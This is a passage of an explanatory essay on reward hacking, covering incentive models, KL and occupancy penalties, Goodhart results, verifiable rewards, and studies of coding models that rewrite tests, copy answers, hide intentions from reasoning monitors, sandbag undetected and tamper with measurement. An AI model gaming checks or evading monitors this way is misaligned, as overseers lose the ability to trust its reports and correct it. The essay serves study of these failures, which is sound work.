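Cheating is the best way to raise either mark, but the teacher can get the student to study by counting both marks toward the grade. If each counts for half, a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade and a unit of cheating adds 1.5. With simple proportional marks like these, any weighting works as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

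If cheating and copying each added 5, no weighting of the marks would lead the student to study. The student could replace one unit of studying with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 of copying, get the same marks and have 0.2 units of effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a scheme that rewards higher marks can lead the student to study only if no such substitution is possible, and that some weighted sum of the marks is then enough.

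This model is closer to AI training than the peacock is. It has no hidden types, and all the student loses by cheating is effort they could have used on something else. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests and for a reviewer's opinion of the code. A real repair improves both, but rewriting the tests improves only the test results, and persuasive comments improve only the reviewer's opinion. A reward that balances the two measures could make the repair the best option, even though each trick improves its own measure more than the repair does.

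*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this analysis to people who do not fully know how the rule works. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improving takes effort but always works, while manipulating takes little effort but may fail. People just short of the threshold always manipulate. Those further away improve if improving takes little effort, but if it takes a lot, everyone who does anything manipulates. Moving the threshold changes who improves and who manipulates but not this overall pattern, so a developer probably could not eliminate gaming just by raising the score needed for a reward.

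Repeated tests may favour honesty, because real improvement lasts from one test to the next. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) looks for conditions under which people who never game a long series of tests do better than people who never improve. In its simulations, never gaming beat random mixtures of gaming and improving. Like these people, a model keeps its skills from one training task to the next, but it also keeps its tricks for gaming the reward.

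Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows every action the student could take and how much each adds to each mark. Developers have no such list for a model, and training may find a trick they had not thought of. If the coding model's figures matched the student's, a balanced reward would favour real repairs. But if training then found a way to rewrite tests that added 7 instead of 3, no weighting of the two measures would make real repairs worthwhile, and the developers would need a new measure or a way to penalise the trick.

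## Can adding a cost to the reward stop a model from gaming it?

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a test. Fixing the code has a cost of 0.4 and rewriting the test has a cost of 0.1, so the model nets 0.6 for real work and 0.9 for faking it. A developer who had read Zahavi might deduct 0.3 from every attempt, but the model would then net 0.3 for real work and 0.6 for a fake. With a deduction of 0.7, real work loses 0.1 and a fake still gains 0.2, so only fakes are worth submitting. As with peacocks' tails, only a differential cost, one that is higher for faking than for real work, can make real work the better choice.

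Now suppose the developer catches a share *d* of the fakes and gives each of them −*P* points instead of 1. A fake then nets 0.9 − *d*(1 + *P*) on average, so honest work comes out ahead once

*d*(1 + *P*) > 0.3.

| Share of fakes caught | Penalty needed to make honest work pay better |
|---|---|
| 30% | Just above 0 (losing the point is almost enough) |
| 10% | More than 2 |
| 1% | More than 29 |

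Using large penalties to make up for poor detection causes trouble if the developer sometimes penalizes honest work. Suppose the developer catches 10% of fakes but also penalizes 8% of honest attempts. Because the two rates differ by only 2 percentage points, the penalty has to exceed 14 to deter faking. At that level, honest work loses 0.6 on average, so the model does best by refusing the task.

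The penalty that developers have used most widely doesn't depend on catching anyone.

### Charging for distance from the starting model

Developers who train a model with human feedback usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, then average over the outputs the trained model produces. The aim is to keep the model where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

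The developers multiply this divergence by a weight, *β*, to get the penalty. A model that maximises its score minus the penalty multiplies the starting odds of each output by *e* to the power of (score ÷ *β*). Suppose the starting model fakes one attempt in a hundred, and a fake nets 0.3 more than an honest attempt, as in the example.

| Weight of the penalty (*β*) | Share of fakes after training |
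|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 80% |

A heavy penalty keeps faking rare, but it also holds back good new solutions. If the starting model also used a better way of fixing code once in a hundred attempts, and that method also netted 0.3 more, the penalty would hold it back just as much as faking. The penalty acts as a differential cost only to the extent that the starting model cheats less often than it works honestly.

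Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the penalty at OpenAI on models from the GPT-3 series. To know the true score of every output, they let a large reward model stand in for the human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then trained language models to score highly on the small ones. The true score first rose and then fell, roughly along the curve

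*s*(*a* − *b* ln *s*),

where *s* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for example, the true score would peak at *s* = 2.7 and be back where it started at *s* = 7.4.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at any given distance from its starting point, but its true score at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty only affected how far the model moved from its starting point, so they described its effect as "akin to early stopping". They warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, which seriously limits how well the result applies to today's models.

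In a similar experiment, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that training without a penalty cut a language model's true score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a penalty that stops training in time is far better than none, but a developer who knew when to stop might have done as well without it.

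### Knowing when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training on a proxy reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal square. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as they trained harder on the proxy.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward, until it reaches a face. The policy then has to slide along the faces, turning further from the proxy's direction as it goes, and may eventually move away from the true goal.

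Suppose a developer knows that the true goal lies at most 30° from the proxy. Any path less than 60° from the proxy is less than 90° from the goal, so the true reward is still rising. Beyond 60° the true reward might be falling, so the rule is to stop at 60°.

The rule prevented the fall in every test. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as continuing would lower the score on any goal within the permitted angle. The developer also has to know the angle. If the true goal lies further from the proxy than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expert judgements, which would be practical only if a small sample is enough.

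### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They show that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

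Suppose a model raises its average score by 1 by occasionally producing a vastly overrated output. If that output scores 100, it has to make up 1% of the model's answers, and if it scores 10,000, only 0.01%. The table gives the KL divergence this requires under two invented assumptions about how likely the starting model was to produce an output with score *x*.

| Score of the overrated output | Share of answers needed | KL divergence if the chance was 1/*x*³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the chance was *e*⁻ˣ (light tail) |
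|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the light tail, higher scores are so much rarer that the model gains nothing by pursuing them. Kwa and colleagues prove that with the heavy tail, a model can reach any proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting behaviour, without becoming any more useful than it was before training. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, a KL penalty works, and relaxing it makes the model more useful without limit.

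Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones, though one of their tests was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated and found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence for 1% of answers would have added over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to true value in practice, and they warn that the errors in future rewards could be heavy-tailed.

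A developer can rule this failure out by capping the score of each output. Capping only the average score does not help, because the model can reach the cap with a few absurd outputs that score extremely high, and keep the penalty small by leaving its other outputs unchanged. The test in the coding example already caps each attempt at 1 point, and faking still comes out 0.3 ahead, so a cap protects against extreme scores but not against ordinary cheating.

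El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same problem for anyone who picks the highest scorers from a large pool, such as job applicants or possible models. They assume that errors are independent of true value and ask how selective the chooser can be. For thick-tailed errors, their suggested rough limit is that selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive if the correlation between score and value is 0.9. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For errors that follow a bell curve, their approximation implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the chooser is picking about one candidate in fifty billion. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

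The harm from excessive selection also varies. When the true value has an upper limit and the errors have an exponential tail, selecting for higher scores eventually stops helping. When the errors follow a power law, which has a thicker tail, the average value of the chosen candidates rises, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that value and error are independent. If both follow bell curves, and value varies more than error, the true value of the selected candidates keeps rising without limit even if the two are correlated. Their second example is closer to cheating, because the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest. Selecting for higher scores then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a thinner tail. A thin tail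 rarely produces a huge error, so an output with a huge score in this example probably has almost no value. Code that does nothing and passes a rewritten test fits this pattern, because nearly all of its score is error.

### Charging for unfamiliar situations

In a long task, a model can make almost the same choice as before at every step and still reach a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a program that doses insulin for simulated patients with diabetes. Its proxy reward emphasises the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less each time. Each choice looks normal, but blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the individual choices stays small despite this drift.

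They therefore penalise changes in the program's occupancy, meaning how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also measure these changes with the chi-squared divergence (*χ*²), which grows faster than KL. If a program makes a situation a thousand times more common, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence and 999 to *χ*².

Their penalty comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the starting policy visits, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

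true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)) ÷ *r*.

If *r* is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 1.8 and *χ*² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.75. If *χ*² is 9 instead, the guaranteed gain is zero, and any further departure from the starting policy could lower the true reward below where it started.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better and only figures in the same row are comparable.

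| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | *χ*² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty produced a worse policy than the starting one in every task. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance, which raised the average speed but left the cars behind them stuck. Training with the occupancy penalty prevented such failures and improved on the starting policy in every task. In the pandemic task, it still achieved little of the possible improvement, since training directly on the true reward reached −2.65.

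These figures slightly overstate how well all the penalties work. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who cannot observe the true reward could not make that choice. A penalty on choices and a penalty on occupancy are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but the difference matters for agents that take many steps with tools.

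Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that programs trained with the occupancy penalty still visited situations that the starting policy never reached, even though the penalty for this is infinite in theory. In practice, a neural network estimates how unusual each situation is, and the original method trained this network too little. Training it longer reduced the visits.

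Liu and colleagues also proposed training against the worst case. Their method considers every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on that reward. It did better than the occupancy penalty in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. The method depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which they set from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They say there is no principled way to choose it.

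All these methods penalize novelty, so they protect best against tricks that the starting model hardly ever uses. They can penalize a new honest solution as much as a new way to cheat, and they barely penalize a bad habit the starting model already has, such as flattering the user.

### Punishing the cheats that get caught

A penalty for detected cheating avoids both drawbacks as long as the detector is accurate. But suppose the developer of the coding model subtracts 1 point from its reward for each fake the checks detect, and the model can disguise its fakes with a little extra work.

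| What the model does | Cost | Chance of being caught | Net with no checks | Net with checks and the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rewrites the test openly | 0.1 | 50% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Rewrites the test in disguise | 0.2 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The fine makes open cheating the worst option and disguised cheating the best. Punishing only detected cheating also favours cheating that goes undetected. A fine above 3 would make honest work the best of these three options. But if the model found a disguise that escaped detection 99% of the time for the same cost, the fine would have to exceed 19.

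A large penalty that is rarely applied can also have no effect on a given round of training. If the checks catch 1% of fakes and a round contains 50 of them, there is a 60% chance that none is caught. The round then reinforces faking as if there were no penalty, and the developer has to rely on later rounds to reverse it.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported such an experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, on coding tasks, and had a second model check that thinking for signs of cheating. Adding a light penalty for such signs to the reward helped. With more training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the written reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate. The researchers advised developers against training hard on the reasoning,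 so that it would still help show what a model was doing.

The same thing seems to happen in animals when punishment depends on discovery. The nursery web spiders that put extra silk on worthless gifts delayed the female's discovery. But paper wasps that attack a rival don't have to know whether her facial markings are honest, because a weak rival loses either way. A developer comes closest to this by running new tests that the model cannot alter, because faulty code will tend to fail them even if nobody suspects a fake.

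## Can an AI's reward be tied to something that cannot be faked?

A test that the model cannot alter works more like the red deer's breastbone than like a fine. The breastbone keeps small stags from sounding like large ones, which makes the roar an index signal. The closest equivalent to such a test in AI training is a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes by checking the output instead of predicting what people would think of it. Developers use verifiable rewards mostly for mathematics and coding.

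*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can game even objective checks like these, contrary to a common assumption, because what a program can check is much narrower than what developers want. The stag's roar has the same weakness, since it is only an indirect guide to his weight, and weight is an imperfect guide to who will win a fight. A verifiable reward likewise ties the score tightly to some fact about the output, but that fact may not correlate with the developers' goal.

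### What each check establishes

A formal proof checker ties reward most tightly to correctness. Mathematicians can write a proof in a computer language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps and accepts the proof only if all of them are legal, so a model gets no reward for sounding confident. If the checker has no bugs, an accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the axioms, however the model found it.

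The checker cannot show that the formal statement means what somebody intended. Suppose developers want a model to prove or refute Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no three positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Whoever translates it for the checker leaves out the word "positive". The model can then refute the statement in one line, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker will correctly accept the refutation. A translator can also include assumptions that contradict each other, from which any conclusion follows. A model that earns a point for each statement it settles will tend to settle these flawed statements first. If the model also writes the formal statements, it can earn more points by writing easy ones.

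Most rewards for mathematics are weaker than this because the program checks only the final answer. A guess on a true-or-false question earns the reward half the time. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluator as a form of compression that gives many different outputs the same score. A sound derivation and an invented one that end in the same number get the same reward, so training favours whichever the model produces more easily.

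Hidden tests give good protection against code that works only on the examples the model has seen. Suppose that developers draw the test inputs at random and that faulty code gets a certain share of all inputs wrong. It passes every test with these probabilities:

| Share of inputs the code gets wrong | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
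| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

More tests catch rarer faults, but some serious faults are very rare. A security hole may open on only one input in a billion, which a random test will almost certainly miss but an attacker will look for. Hidden tests also become less secret if developers reuse them for thousands of rounds of training, because each pass or fail gives the training process a little information about them.

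In a simulator, developers can calculate the reward from the complete state of the simulated world, so the model has no sensor to fool. The reward is then guaranteed to reflect what happened in the simulation, but the same thing might not happen in the real world. If the simulated floor pushes back slightly too hard, training may produce a walk that depends on the error, and a real robot that walks this way will fall over. Even a perfect simulator cannot correct a badly chosen score. The boat that circled for points and the cars that blocked a motorway entrance both scored well in simulators that worked as intended.

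Physical measurements avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but an instrument responds only to conditions at its sensor. If developers reward a heating system for a thermometer reading of 20°C, it can earn the reward by warming the room or just the air around the thermometer. Hanoi's bounty on rat tails had the same flaw. Tails were hard to counterfeit, but a tail did not prove that the rat was dead.

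### Passing tests that nobody can pass honestly

Coding offers the best evidence of how often models exploit a check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they altered one expected answer, so that a test might require a program to report that 7 is not prime. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model that passed must have cheated.

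GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to large software projects. It passed only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

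| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The looser instructions also forbade the model to modify the tests. The strictest ones told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They worked far better on puzzles than on real software, where developers most need them. The option to stop worked well on OpenAI's models but much less well on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models retry after a failure, as training does, raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

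Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, because a model can hardly give the wrong answer a test requires if it doesn't know what that answer is. This removed the opportunity to cheat, so the drop isn't evidence that the models had become less inclined to. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because honest programmers use tests to find out what a project needs. When Zhong and colleagues let the models read the tests but not change them, scores on the original tasks recovered, but some of the cheating remained.

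They also asked other language models to spot the cheating from records of the attempts. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the real software, so a developer who relied on them to penalise cheating there would miss at least a third of it. All these figures come from 2025 models, and newer models may cheat more or less often, but the method still works on any model that can write code.

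### When the test is wrong

ImpossibleBench uses deliberately broken tests, but ordinary benchmarks also contain many broken tests. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench problems, each checked by three engineers. The model sees a description of a bug but not the tests its fix must pass.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

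- In 35.5% the tests insisted on details that the description did not require. One test looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so most correct repairs failed.
- In 18.8% the tests checked for extra features. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the description mentioned only the last.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models, so the share it found faulty, 59.4%, is too high for the whole benchmark. But it found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the best honest score would be about 84%, and the leading models had already reached 80.9%. Small improvements near that level are weak evidence of better coding ability.

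Some models probably passed a few of the faulty tests from memory. SWE-bench draws on public software that AI developers also use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a setting that the description left out but the hidden tests required. The model had learned of the setting from the software's release notes, which had been public for years.

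OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

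If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Some broken tests make this easy because they accept incomplete work. This was the fault the engineers cited most often in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

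*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts are fairly close to that, at 23% and 25%, after excluding tests that were too lenient, which don't make a task unsolvable.

Developers can correct a faulty test, one that gives the wrong verdict on honest work, by reading it carefully. But a model can also game a test by trying to pass it without doing the task. Even a flawless task description and fair tests do not prevent a model from copying the answer.

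In training, however, faulty tests encourage gaming. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts cheat, that cheating always passes, and that honest attempts pass a sound test half the time. Cheats would then make up about 2% of the rewarded attempts on tasks with sound tests, but all of them on tasks whose tests reject every correct solution. Training on many such faulty tasks would teach the model that some problems can only be solved by cheating.

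OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In September 2026 it published a set of early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines include avoiding rewards for hacks in the first line of defence, and recommend that AI agents and people clean the training tasks before use.

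### Eleven hours or 270?

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading OpenAI model, on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy.

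The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts. The last column shows the effect on a hypothetical model that attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 30% |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 60% |
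| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 80% |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This underestimates a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly but cheated because it was quicker. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any means, including cheating.

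METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

### Interfering with the measurement

A model can also earn a high score by changing whatever reports on its work. Wang and colleagues list tests, logs, software tools and the channels through which overseers observe a system as possible targets, and treat such tampering as the most advanced form of reward hacking. Better tests don't prevent it, because the score no longer depends on what the test examines. The stag's breastbone limits his roar partly because he cannot move it. A check on a model is as secure only if the model cannot access the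 system that runs the check.

Developers therefore try to keep the two apart. They can restore the original tests before scoring, as Zhong and colleagues did, or run the scoring on a separate computer. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can edit. Separation depends on security, which capable models may be able to defeat. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that isolating a highly capable model is not enough without also monitoring it.

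### Leaving evidence out of the reward

Developers can also learn from evidence that has no effect on a model's reward. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, can be evidence of this kind. It is then a cue, like the carbon dioxide that mosquitoes follow. If graders score the reasoning, training shapes it for its effect on them, and it becomes a signal. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a model trained this way learned to cheat without writing down that it meant to.

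According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has not always followed this recommendation. It disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside researcher examined OpenAI's evidence that this did no damage and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

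In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. It found the model's rather obvious misbehaviour reassuring, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. An early test of whether models could disguise their reasoning was also encouraging. Researchers gave models instructions about how to reason, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" in their reasoning while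 answering a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the fall a "substantial decrease". Forkast, a news site, puts Astra's success at controlling its reasoning at 60.9%, against 16.1% for Sol. The March figure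 of 0.3% probably comes from a different version of the test, so it isn't directly comparable with these two.

These findings, like most of the evidence, show what Astra can do when somebody asks it to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text. But METR had warned that fewer violations combined with less revealing reasoning would be hard to interpret.

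Other things besides grading can spoil this cue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write, as rough indicators of monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text to begin with also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve control. The earlier study had found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sharply reduced control, so its effect seems to depend on how developers do it. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

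Astra's architecture may have contributed. It runs some of its network's layers repeatedly, which can let a model do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

Mosquitoes can rely on a mammal's breath as a cue because the mammal has to breathe out. A model's written reasoning is similarly reliable when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. OpenAI thinks Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Developers can also use more computing to preserve the cue. In the earlier monitorability study, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier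 to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax".

Competition discourages companies from accepting such a tax alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared safety thresholds for all developers, the first focused on monitorability. They left open how the thresholds would be enforced. A threshold would give every company a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable. But a company could meet it by rewarding its models for reasoning that passes the monitorability tests, and the reward would then depend on the reasoning again.
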